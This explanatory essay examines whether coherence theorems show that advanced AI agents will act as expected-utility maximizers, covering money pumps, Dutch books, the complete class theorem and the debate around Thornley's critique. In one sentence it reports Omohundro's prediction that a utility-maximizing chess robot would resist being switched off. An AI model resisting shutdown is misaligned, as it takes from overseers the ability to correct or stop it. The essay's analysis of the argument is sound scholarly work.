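# Coherence of policies, coherence of preferences, and what coherence theorems show about AI agents

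## Preferences, policies and the coherence argument

The coherence argument in AI safety concerns how advanced AI systems will make decisions. Economists and philosophers have long observed that an agent whose preferences conflict can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. The standard remedy is to have preferences that fit expected utility theory, the main mathematical theory of choice under uncertainty. Some writers on AI have concluded that sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximizes expected utility, because any other agent is liable to losses it could have avoided. On a rival view, an avoidable loss is a fault in the agent's policy, the rule that determines what it does in every situation it might face. If so, an agent with a good policy could avoid the loss without having the preferences that expected utility theory requires.

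### Preferences, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that covers everything the agent cares about. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Almost any action with an uncertain result is a lottery. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might mean a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry.

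An agent prefers one lottery to another if it would choose the first when it could have either. Bales uses this behavioural definition for AI systems because the aim is only to predict what they will do, and the definition leaves open whether they have anything like desires. An agent is indifferent between two lotteries if it regards them as exactly equal, so that any improvement to either, however small, would make it choose that one.

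A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of probability times utility:

EU(X) = p₁ × u(o₁) + p₂ × u(o₂) + … + pₙ × u(oₙ)

Expected utility is calculated in the same way as the average payoff of a bet. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. The theory uses utility instead of money because people care about other things too, and because an extra £100 usually matters less to someone who already has a lot of money. In an example from Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an agent turns down a 20% chance of £1,000 in favour of £100 for certain, although the gamble is worth £200 on average. Expected utility theory can describe this agent. If £0 has utility 0, £100 has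 utility 1 and £1,000 has utility 4, then the gamble has an expected utility of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the utility of 1 from the certain £100.

Only the relative spacing of an agent's utilities matters. Doubling them all, or adding a million to each, doesn't change any of its choices.

### The four axioms

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries can be described as maximizing expected utility if and only if those preferences satisfy four axioms. A result of this type is called a representation theorem.

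- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. With a choice of an apple or an orange, it prefers the apple, prefers the orange, or counts them as equal.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z. An agent that prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water.
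- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does so after someone mixes each of them with the same third lottery at the same probability. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse. An agent that prefers £20 to £10, and £10 to a broken leg, will give up a certain £10 for a near-certain £20 if the risk to the leg is small enough.

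Completeness is a substantive requirement, though it can look trivial because an agent with two options has to do something. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), a book-length defence of the axioms, describes someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange, and so neither prefers one nor is indifferent. The sign of such a preferential gap is that a small improvement to one option does not close it. If the person still has no preference when a penny is added to the apple, they were not indifferent before.

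Each axiom has a particular role in turning preferences into numbers. The best available outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. For any outcome in between, completeness and continuity help guarantee that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and some gamble between the best and worst. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the outcome's utility. Schwarz's cautious agent, for instance, would be indifferent between £100 and a 25% chance of £1,000, so £100 gets a utility of 0.25 on this scale. Independence then allows us to replace each outcome in a larger lottery with its matching gamble. This leaves a single gamble between best and worst, and its chance of the best outcome is the expected utility of the original lottery. Transitivity ensures that ranking lotteries by this number agrees with the agent's own ranking.

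All of this describes preferences that already satisfy the axioms. The usual argument for why an agent should satisfy them, as Schwarz presents it, is that an agent that does not will make plainly bad choices in some multi-stage problems.

### From preferences to policies

Problems with several stages require more than a list of preferences. A policy is a map from what an agent has observed to what it does. If the agent might make any of n observations and has k actions available after each, it has kⁿ possible policies, because a policy must specify an action for every observation, including those that never occur.

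Suppose the owner of the umbrella can check a weather forecast before leaving home. The forecast predicts rain half the time and is right 80% of the time, whether it predicts rain or dry weather. With two possible forecasts and two possible actions, there are four policies. There are also four possible worlds, one for each combination of forecast and weather. Each policy determines the outcome in every world, so adding up the probabilities of the worlds with the same outcome gives one lottery over outcomes for each policy.

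| Policy | Dry, hands free | Dry, carrying umbrella | Wet, hands free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Take it if the forecast is rain | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Take it if the forecast is dry | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Never take it | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the owner cares only about staying dry and having free hands, the policy of taking the umbrella when the forecast is dry is clearly a mistake. It leaves the hands free half the time, as following the forecast does, but gives a 60% chance of staying dry instead of 90%. The policy is dominated, meaning that another available policy is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and at least as good in all others.

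Three policies pass this test, and dominance doesn't determine which of them to pick, so the agent still needs some ranking of the lotteries. With utilities of 10 for dry with free hands, 7 for dry with the umbrella and 0 for wet, following the forecast has the highest expected utility, at 7.5, compared with 7 for always taking the umbrella. If getting wet has a utility of −10 instead, always taking the umbrella is best, at 7 compared with 6.5 for following the forecast. An agent could also use a ranking that isn't based on expected utility. For example, it might require free hands at least half the time and, within that limit, minimize the chance of getting wet. That rule violates independence if the agent applies it widely. In this one decision, however, it picks following the forecast, as the first set of utilities did, and the agent suffers no avoidable loss from using it.

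Everyone in the debate agrees that an agent needs some way of ranking policies, but they disagree about where the ranking has to be consistent. One side holds that the preferences behind each individual choice should be consistent with those behind every other choice the agent might face. The other side asks only that the policy as a whole be good.

### Paying to go in a circle

In the simplest case of avoidable loss, a traveller prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, credits the example to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The traveller starts in San Francisco and pays $30 for a taxi to Berkeley, $30 for another to San Jose, and $30 for a third back to San Francisco. Each ride takes her to a city she prefers to the one she is leaving, but she ends up where she started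 with $90 less than if she had stayed there.

Her preferences violate transitivity, so no assignment of numbers to the three cities can represent them. Any consistent ordering of the cities would have saved her the fares. The example gives no reason to favour one ordering over another, and Yudkowsky says explicitly that such arguments leave an agent free to want anything. The example also concerns only one axiom, transitivity. We would need a different example for a traveller who merely had no preference between two of the cities, or who disliked risk in a way that violates independence.

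Circular preferences alone also don't make the traveller pay to go around the circle. If she knows that exactly three rides will be on offer, she can work backwards from the last one. In San Jose she would take the taxi to San Francisco, so riding from Berkeley to San Jose would lead her back to San Francisco at the cost of two more fares. She prefers Berkeley to that, so she stops there. She has paid one fare for a city she likes better than the one she left, which is no loss by her own standards. Gustafsson and Schwarz both respond with a different arrangement of offers, in which an agent with circular preferences that looks ahead still pays for what it could have kept. A series of offers that leads to such a payment even though the agent knows the offers in advance is called a money pump.

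### The argument about AI

Omohundro was the first to turn these ideas into a prediction about machines, in a 2007 paper, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, and a talk published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007). He started from losses rather than axioms because, as he conceded in the talk, it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated origin will obey any given list of axioms. He thought the stronger argument was that a system that doesn't obey them will suffer losses. He called the sources of these losses vulnerabilities, and described a vulnerability as something that "burns up your resources with no benefit from your perspective". He concluded that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent, with a utility function and a probability for each way the world might be.

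Omohundro expected AI to get rid of its vulnerabilities because it could improve itself. Evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that animals actually meet. He described a bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month, because evolution had not prepared it for bumpers. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own design could search for weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. In a later talk, which he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the system would remove its irrationalities if doing so did not take too many resources. More alarmingly, he predicted in the same talk that a chess-playing robot that maximized expected utility would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off.

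Yudkowsky's essay for the website Arbital became the best-known statement of the argument. One of its examples involves neither circular preferences nor an adversary. Robert, a hospital administrator, has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. Suppose he buys a liver transplant that saves one life for $1 million and turns down a dialysis machine that would save three lives for $100,000. Buying the machine instead would save two more lives and leave $900,000 over. If Robert cannot save more lives by rearranging his purchases within the budget, he must be spending as if every life had the same price, apart from complications with purchases too large to fit the remaining budget. He need not have any price in mind. If he accepts everything under $500,000 a life and rejects everything over $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, any price in that range describes his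 behaviour equally well.

This example fits the policy view better than it may seem to. The transplant is a good purchase on its own, and the waste appears only when the transplant is compared with the machine Robert declined. The requirement to avoid waste applies to the budget as a whole, and the consistent price follows from that requirement.

Yudkowsky generalizes from cases like this to a large family of theorems which, in his view, all point towards probabilities and utilities. He describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute. He therefore predicts only that a powerful AI will look to humans approximately like an agent that maximizes expected utility if they cannot see it wasting what it values. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) had made the stronger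 prediction that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions.

Stripped to its premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated policies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not follow dominated policies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

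This follows the version in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who sets out the argument to reject it and denies that any theorem establishes the first premise. Bales splits that premise into four, one for each axiom, and each needs its own money pump. He supports the second premise with a reason that does not depend on self-improvement. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system that others can exploit is to that extent incompetent. He also adds the premise that knowing an AI acts as if it maximizes expected utility helps to predict what it will do. Without this premise, the conclusion could be true but of no practical use.

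### Where the fault lies

The policy view casts doubt on the first premise. Its philosophical basis is clearest in Rabinowicz's *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books*. He found that the standard schemes for exploiting an agent work only if the agent is "disunified", meaning that it decides on each offer separately instead of on the whole package. An agent that considered the three taxi rides together would see that refusing all of them is better than accepting all of them. Rabinowicz takes such arguments to show only that an agent should have preferences that satisfy the constraints if it wants to be able to decide piecemeal. He acknowledges that deciding everything together is often burdensome and that people may be unable to control what they will do later.

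Gustafsson instead blames the structure of the agent's preferences. In his money pump for circular preferences, the agent's first choice, to pay at the outset, seems rational given what it prefers. But because of how those preferences are structured, the agent cannot count on itself to make the later choices that would let it keep its money. His reply relies on separability, the assumption that what is rational at a point in a decision tree depends only on what can still be reached from there.

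Versions of the policy view vary widely in strength. In the most modest version, only dominated policies are faulty, so preferences that break the axioms need no correction as long as the agent's policy is not dominated. Thornley applies this idea to incomplete preferences, arguing that an agent can keep its preferential gaps and still avoid the loss if its policy takes account of the options it has passed up and never selects anything it likes less than one of them. The most radical version concerns an updateless agent, which still gives weight to possibilities that its observations have ruled out. Such an agent therefore makes a single choice of policy, and there is no other choice for it to be consistent with.

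## What the cited theorems prove

The first premise of the coherence argument is that an agent that cannot be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow dominated policies. Its proponents usually support it by citing well-known theorems. Thornley compared each of these theorems with the premise. Most of them are not about losses. The exceptions are the Dutch book results, which are about beliefs, and the complete class theorem, which is about policies but assumes an agent that already has utilities.

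### Representation theorems

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem links the four axioms to expected utility. It concerns a single ranking of lotteries and involves no offers or sequence of choices. An umbrella owner who insists on having free hands at least half the time violates independence. The theorem implies that expected utility cannot represent this owner's preferences, but not that the owner will ever pay for something that was free. Showing that the violation leads to a loss takes a separate argument, such as a money pump. Thornley points out that the conclusion of a money-pump argument is not a theorem, because it depends on assumptions about how agents choose, and those assumptions could be false.

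The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also takes the probabilities in each lottery as given. This assumption fits a casino, where anyone can work out the odds, better than it fits most decisions. Leonard Savage's theorem, from the 1950s, derives the probabilities from the agent's preferences. Savage considers preferences between acts, where an act assigns an outcome to each way the world might be. Suppose an agent would rather have £10 if it rains tomorrow than £10 if a coin lands heads. Savage takes this to mean that the agent treats rain as more likely than heads. Given enough comparisons like this, and axioms that keep them consistent, he derives a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, such that the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility.

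Savage assumes that preferences between acts are complete and transitive. He also assumes that the agent can divide the world into events so small that changing the outcome in any one of them would not reverse a preference. An agent that recognizes only four possible worlds fails this second condition but can still maximize expected utility. So an agent can violate one of Savage's axioms without making a mistake or losing money.

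The theorem of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey does not distinguish between acts and events. Its agent ranks propositions, such as "it will rain" or "I will take the umbrella", by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The central axiom, averaging, requires that if an agent would rather learn that tomorrow will be sunny than that it will be foggy, it ranks the news that it will be one or the other somewhere in between. Completeness and transitivity are again among the axioms. The conclusion is a little weaker than Savage's, because the same preferences can usually fit more than one combination of probabilities and utilities. Like the theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, this theorem establishes which preferences have a numerical description, but not what happens to an agent whose preferences lack one.

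### Dutch books and Cox's theorem

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent considers fair individually but that together guarantee a loss. Suppose someone gives rain and no rain a probability of 0.6 each. By those probabilities, 60p is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if it rains, and for one that pays £1 if it stays dry. Someone who buys both pays £1.20 and collects £1 whether or not it rains.

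An agent is open to a Dutch book if and only if its degrees of belief break the laws of probability. The example illustrates how breaking the laws leaves an agent open to a Dutch book. For the other direction, suppose the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws. Then every bet it considers fair has an expected profit of zero by its own probabilities, and so does any collection of such bets. A collection that lost money in every possible case would have a negative expected profit, so no collection of these bets can do that.

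A second Dutch book result is about learning. Under the standard rule, conditionalization, an agent that learns something should adopt the probabilities it previously had conditional on learning it. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.5 and a forecast is right 80% of the time whether or not it rains, so the probability of rain given a forecast of rain is 0.8. An agent plans to raise its probability of rain only to 0.6 when it hears such a forecast. A bookmaker who knows this plan can proceed as follows.

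1. Before the forecast, the bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 80p that pays £1 if it rains, with a full refund if the forecast is for dry weather.
2. The two also make a side bet at even odds. The agent receives 10p if the forecast is for rain and pays 10p if it is for dry weather.
3. If the forecast is for rain, the bookmaker buys the first bet back for 60p, which the agent now considers a fair price.

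The agent ends up 10p worse off whatever the forecast. If the forecast is for rain, the agent loses 20p on the first bet and wins 10p on the side bet. If it is for dry weather, the agent gets a refund on the first bet and loses 10p on the side bet.

Each trade is fair by the agent's probabilities at the time. The loss comes from combining its earlier prices with its rule for changing them, so the fault is in the agent's policy and not in any single trade. But the result concerns only beliefs. As Thornley notes, an agent can obey every law of probability and still have preferences that violate any of the four axioms.

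The Dutch book results also assume that the agent will trade at prices that match its probabilities, whatever bets it already holds. An agent that trades this way values each gamble at its expected payoff in money. The argument therefore assumes a simple kind of expected utility maximization, so it can't be used to show that an agent should maximize expected utility.

Richard Cox's theorem derives probability from axioms about how degrees of belief fit together, without involving bets, preferences or losses. For example, an agent's confidence in "A and B" may depend only on its confidence in A and on how confident it would be in B if A were true. Its confidence in "not A" may depend only on its confidence in A. Two ways of working out the same degree of belief must agree. Given these requirements and some technical conditions, the agent's degrees of belief are probabilities up to a change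 of scale. Suppose an agent records its confidence that a fair coin will land heads as 0.25, and its confidence in two heads in a row as 0.0625. These numbers are the squares of the usual probabilities, so taking square roots gives 0.5 and 0.25.

### The dispute over the name

Thornley used "coherence theorem" to mean a theorem that would establish the first premise. He concluded in the title of his post that no such theorems exist.

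Many readers thought this definition was too narrow. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared the title to a denial that there are impossibility theorems about voting. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining ranked votes satisfies a certain list of reasonable conditions. People can dispute the conditions, but nobody concludes that the theorem doesn't exist. Another commenter suggested counting as a coherence theorem any theorem that derives a property of an agent from principles the agent follows. Thornley accepted that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem meets this definition. But the existence of coherence theorems in this sense doesn't support the first premise.

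Earlier usage was not consistent either. *Coherence theorems*, a reference page on Arbital, which also published Yudkowsky's essay, describes the typical result much as Thornley does. It says that an agent must be following dominated strategies if we cannot view its behaviour as fitting one consistent ordering of preferences. But the page's examples, which Thornley quotes, include Cox's theorem and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, neither of which fits this description.

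Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Thornley by proving a small theorem that does start from the absence of losses. Suppose that for any two possible worlds, an agent has a price it would pay to switch from one to the other, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent to switch. Suppose also that no round trip costs the agent money overall. Then if the agent would pay to go from world 1 to world 2, and from world 2 to world 3, someone must pay it to go back to world 1, because otherwise the round trip would cost it money. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Shah had already noted that the set-up assumes completeness, since the agent has a definite price for every switch.

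Shah and Thornley agreed about the mathematics but disagreed about whether leaving completeness out of informal descriptions had misled anyone. Shah argued that a description of a theorem in ordinary English always leaves out some of its conditions, and that critics, including Shah, had already objected that coherence arguments cannot show that an agent must have preferences at all. Thornley thought that omitting a condition everybody grants is harmless, but that omitting completeness was a serious error because it is one of the things the coherence argument is supposed to establish.

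Another objection was that hardly anyone believes the strong claim Thornley was attacking. A very powerful AI might satisfy the axioms everywhere except in one situation that never arises, and no utility function would represent it exactly. Thornley answered that he was attacking the much weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility will follow a dominated policy in at least one possible situation. None of the cited theorems proves even this weaker claim.

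Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro promised to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from a lack of vulnerabilities. On Thornley's reading, Omohundro showed that an agent should avoid circular preferences and then treated the remaining preferences as a complete ranking. But an ordering without circles can still leave many pairs unranked. For example, "is an ancestor of" never goes in a circle, but it does not rank two sisters. For choices with known probabilities, Omohundro relied on a 1987 paper by Green, who assumes every axiom except independence and claims only to give independence some qualified support.

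### The complete class theorem

The complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, comes closest to the first premise, because it concerns whether one policy dominates another. We can illustrate it with the umbrella example, using new payoffs. Carrying the umbrella has a utility of 8 if it rains and 6 if it stays dry. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. The forecast is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. This time the probability of rain is unknown, so we calculate each policy's average utility separately for rainy days and dry days. For instance, following the forecast means carrying the umbrella on 80% of rainy days, which gives an average utility of 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4 on those days.

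| Policy | Rain | Dry | Best if the probability of rain is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 8 | 6 | above 2/3 |
| Always leave | 0 | 10 | below 1/9 |
| Follow the forecast | 6.4 | 9.2 | between 1/9 and 2/3 |
| Do the opposite | 1.6 | 6.8 | never best |

Following the forecast dominates doing the opposite, since it is better in both kinds of weather. No policy dominates any of the other three. The last column comes from weighting the two payoffs by the probability of rain, p. Following the forecast has an expected utility of 6.4p + 9.2(1 − p), and always carrying has 8p + 6(1 − p). They are equal when p is 2/3. Following the forecast and always leaving are equal when p is 1/9. In this example, the undominated policies are exactly the ones that are best for some probability of rain.

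The theorem generalizes this pattern. Suppose there are finitely many states of the world and the agent can randomize, for example by tossing a coin to decide which policy to follow. Let vᵢ(π) be the expected utility of policy π when the true state is i.

- If no available policy dominates π, then there are probabilities p₁, …, pₙ for the states such that π maximizes p₁v₁(π) + … + pₙvₙ(π).
- If π maximizes this sum for some probabilities that are all greater than zero, then no available policy dominates π.

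The second part needs probabilities greater than zero because an agent has no reason to care about its payoff in a state it considers impossible. For example, a heavier umbrella might be just as good in the rain but have a utility of only 5 in the dry. An owner who is certain of rain maximizes expected utility by carrying the heavier umbrella, although the lighter one dominates it.

If there are also only finitely many observations and actions, as there are here, we can always choose probabilities in the first part that are all greater than zero. So no policy dominates π if and only if π is best under some such probabilities. Thornley states the theorem in this form. With infinitely many actions, this equivalence can fail because some undominated policies are best only if the agent gives a state zero probability. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (2021) restores the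 equivalence by allowing infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number.

The theorem's name comes from statistics. Henrik Hult's *Lecture Notes* defines a class of policies as complete if every policy outside the class is dominated by one inside it. Wikipedia's *Complete class theorem* cites a version from a textbook by Thomas Ferguson, which says that if there are finitely many states, the policies that are best under some assignment of probabilities to those states form a complete class. An agent whose policy is outside that class could therefore switch to one inside it and do at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

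The proof represents each policy as a point on a graph, with its payoff in the rain on the horizontal axis and its payoff in the dry on the vertical axis. Randomizing between two policies gives every point on the straight line between them, so the available points form a region with no dents or holes. If nothing dominates a policy, no available point lies above it and to its right. We can therefore draw a straight line through the policy's point with every available point on or below it. The line slopes downwards or is flat or vertical, and its slope gives the probabilities. In the example, the edge of the region from "always leave" to "follow the forecast" has a slope of −1/8, and the edge from there to "always carry" has a slope of −2. These slopes give odds on rain of 1 to 8 and 2 to 1, or probabilities of 1/9 and 2/3. With more than two states, a flat surface replaces the line. Hult uses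 the same step to find probabilities in his proof of a related result, the minimax theorem.

Randomizing is essential to the proof. Suppose there is no forecast, but the owner can wear a hat, with a utility of 4 in the rain and 7 in the dry. Neither carrying the umbrella nor leaving it dominates the hat. Yet the hat is never the best choice, because it beats carrying only if the probability of rain is below 1/5 and beats leaving only if that probability is above 3/7. If the owner could not randomize, wearing the hat would therefore be an undominated policy that doesn't maximize expected utility under any probability of rain. Tossing a coin to decide whether to carry the umbrella dominates the hat, because it gives an average utility of 4 in the rain and 8 in the dry.

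The probabilities in the theorem don't have to be reasonable, or even be beliefs. An owner who never carries an umbrella in a rainy city acts as if the chance of rain were below 1/9, and the theorem allows this. But it requires the owner to act on the same probabilities in different decisions, if we treat those decisions together. Suppose the owner always leaves the umbrella at home but also accepts a bet that adds 1 to utility if it rains and subtracts 2 if it stays dry, which makes sense only if the probability of rain is above 2/3. Neither choice is dominated on its own. Together they give 1 in the rain and 8 in the dry, while following the forecast and refusing the bet gives 6.4 and 9.2, which is better in both cases. As with Robert's hospital budget, the inconsistency shows up only when we look at the whole policy.

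An agent that maximizes expected utility also faces no conflict between the best policy and the best choice after each observation. Hult shows that a policy's overall expected loss is the average of its expected losses after each observation. Suppose the probability of rain is 1/2. After a forecast of rain, it rises to 0.8, and carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 7.6, compared with 2 for leaving it. After a dry forecast, it falls to 0.2, and leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 8, compared with 6.4 for carrying it. An owner who decides only after seeing the forecast will therefore follow the best policy.

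### What the theorem assumes about utilities

The description of the problem included the utilities 8, 6, 0 and 10. The complete class theorem takes an agent's utilities as given and derives probabilities, so it cannot show that an agent must have utilities or that its preferences must be complete. If the owner has a preferential gap between getting wet and carrying an umbrella, there may be no single number to put in the table.

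Thornley and Shah agreed on a more careful version of the first premise: if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, then by the complete class theorem it is liable to follow dominated policies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Even this version understates what the theorem assumes, because a complete and transitive ranking only puts outcomes in order, and the theorem also depends on the distances between them. If the hat's payoffs are raised to 5 in the rain and 7.8 in the dry, all six outcomes stay in the same order, but no coin toss now dominates the hat, and the hat is the best choice if the probability of rain is 1/3. Determining whether a policy is dominated therefore requires utilities that already represent how the agent compares gambles with known chances. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides such utilities, but only for an agent that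 satisfies all four axioms, including independence. The complete class theorem then extends expected utility from known chances to states whose chances nobody has specified.

In the comments on Thornley's post, Yudkowsky challenged him on completeness and offered his own arguments for the missing axioms. He argued for transitivity on the grounds that an agent with circular preferences will pay a penny for each trade around the circle. Yudkowsky also expected an agent with no preference between two goods to accept a swap in either direction, so he could choose whichever swap helped complete a money pump. He claimed that these two arguments and the complete class theorem together amount to at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the penny argument rules out only circular preferences, while transitivity requires more, and that an agent with preferential gaps can protect itself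 from money pumps by taking account of the options it has turned down.

Yudkowsky then asked what such an agent would do that was incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which also cannot be dominated, because it has no preferences. Thornley thought the rock was a bad comparison because we can describe it as indifferent between all options, and indifference is compatible with completeness. His own example was an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A and has a preferential gap between each of these and B. He went through the proof to show where it fails for this agent. Without completeness, the agent has no utility function, so there are no payoffs to draw as points, no line to separate them, and no slope to read as a probability.

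Thornley is right that the theorem does not apply to his agent. Yudkowsky's two additional steps are money pumps, and whether they work depends on how an agent treats options it has passed up. Adding them to a theorem produces an argument with a disputed premise. But Thornley's example described an agent's preferences, not the behaviour Yudkowsky had asked for.

### A theorem about staying put

*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (John Wentworth and David Lorell, 2024), a more recent result, starts from behaviour. It considers an agent that moves between states for a fixed number of steps. The agent's action determines the next state with certainty, and its policy can depend on the time and the current state. Only the final state has value. A policy is optimal for a given set of values if, wherever the agent starts, no other policy would take it to a more valuable final state.

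Suppose the traveller from the taxi example can go from any of the three cities to any other for free each day, and her policy is always to stay where she is. If she starts in Berkeley, she ends in Berkeley, although she could have ended in San Francisco or San Jose, so the policy is optimal only if Berkeley is at least as valuable as each of them. The same reasoning applies if she starts in San Francisco or San Jose. The policy is therefore optimal only if all three cities have the same value, in which case every policy is optimal. The proof works for any number of states, as long as the agent can always reach every state from every other.

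The full theorem covers other policies too. Work backwards from the end, giving each earlier state the value of the best final state that the agent can still reach from it:

V(S, t) = the largest V(S′, t + 1) among the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step

An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest value. Suppose the agent can move to either A or B from each of two states, and its policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. The policy can be optimal only if A and B have equal values, so the final states it reaches from A and from B must also have equal values. These equalities can link up, so if X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z. If they link all the final states, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. Otherwise, we can sort the final states into groups that must have equal values, put the groups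 in an order that fits the agent's choices, and number them in that order. The policy is then optimal if each final state's value is its group's number.

Wentworth had treated circular preferences in a similar way a few months earlier, in *Coherence of Caches and Agents* (2024). In his example, an agent trades a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. If its choices are optimal, the carrot must be worth at least as much as the cookie, the pizza at least as much as the carrot, and the cookie at least as much as the pizza, so all three have the same value. If we also require the agent to choose at random between options of equal value, no values fit its behaviour.

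The post compares values with a list of numbers stored in a computer's memory. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it, so if three successive entries are 3, 5 and 11, we know there is an error without checking the rest. The values in the formula above have to fit together in the same way. In one of the post's examples, a player has ten turns to change a whole number using four operations, and only the final number counts. From 23, the operations lead to 23, 25, 22 or 70. So the value of having 23 with five turns left must equal the highest value of those four numbers with four turns left, whatever final number the player wants. An observer who doesn't know a system's goal could therefore still find that its stored values fit no goal about the final number.

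A common objection to money pumps is that nobody will offer an AI the required series of trades. Wentworth and Lorell answer this objection with a theorem that involves no adversary or trades. The theorem also extends to agents that are only approximately optimal. If staying put always comes within some small amount of the best achievable value, then the values of all the final states lie within that amount of each other.

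The theorem's main assumption is that the agent values only the final state. If the agent could also value what happens along the way, any policy would be optimal for some values, because we could reward each action the policy selects. Wentworth and Lorell therefore consider coherence a substantive requirement only for an agent that is trying to influence something far from its present choice, such as the state of the world much later. The theorem gives a precise sense in which a rock, whose policy is to stay put, is not trying to bring about any particular future.

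The theorem involves no uncertainty, so it has no bearing on independence, an axiom about lotteries. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails completely if the agent is unsure which state it is in. They would also like a theorem that derives the agent's probabilities along with its values, which this one does not do. A comment on their post makes the more basic criticism that a coherence theorem should start with preferences and prove that the agent has utilities over outcomes, whereas this one assumes that outcomes have numerical values. As a result, it cannot represent a preferential gap. For example, a person who cannot compare an apple with an orange might keep whichever one they have. Under the theorem, this implies that the two are equally valuable, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

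How much the theorem rules out also depends on the environment. A comment on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes an environment in which the agent can never return to an earlier state and can reach each state by only one route. The agent never faces the same choice from two different positions there, so it cannot choose inconsistently, and every policy is optimal for some unequal values. Any environment takes this form if we count the agent's complete memory as part of its state, because no two histories are the same.

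This matters for Thornley's agent, whose choices depend on the options it has turned down. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does not cover such an agent, because it assumes that the agent has no memory apart from the current state. If we add the agent's memory to the state, the theorem no longer rules anything out. Suppose instead that the agent can remember, but that only the fruit and money it ends up with have value. It might keep an apple when it could have had an orange, and on another occasion keep an orange when it could have had an apple and a penny. These choices are both optimal only if an apple is worth at least as much as an apple and a penny. But the agent prefers to have the penny, so no values that reflect this preference make its policy optimal. Whether the agent loses anything by choosing this way depends on what it is offered and in what order.

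## Money pumps and whether passed-up options matter

A money pump describes one agent facing one contrived series of offers, but philosophers use it to criticize every agent with the same kind of preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson supports this generalization with two claims. The first is that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free. The second is that if preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. Otherwise, whether someone is rational would depend on which offers they happened to receive.

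The rarity of money pumps is therefore not an objection to the argument. Gustafsson says explicitly that he is not trying to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects. A comment on the LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* similarly distinguishes people who worry about actual exploitation from people who treat exploitability as a symptom of inconsistency. Treating it as a symptom makes the argument easier to defend as a claim about rationality, but less useful for making predictions. Omohundro expected AI to remove its vulnerabilities because they use up resources, but a vulnerability does this only if someone exploits it.

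### A pump with prices

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the earliest example in 1955. A candidate for a university job could be a full professor on $5,000 a year, an associate professor on $5,500, or an assistant professor on $6,000. When two jobs are one rank apart, she prefers the more prestigious one, because $500 is not much money. But she prefers assistant to full professor, because $1,000 is enough to outweigh the prestige, so her preferences go in a circle.

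In Gustafsson's version, she already has an offer of the full professorship, and a corrupt dean charges her $20 for each change to her contract. She pays to become an assistant professor, then an associate professor, and finally a full professor. She now has the job she started with and $60 less. Decision theorists call her way of choosing myopic because she treats each offer as if it were the only one.

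This version is not very convincing, because the dean knows all three offers in advance and she does not. If she knows them too, she can work backwards from the last one, as the traveller could with her taxi rides. This method, called backward induction, leads her to stop after one trade. She is then an assistant professor and $20 poorer, so the dean has not exploited her.

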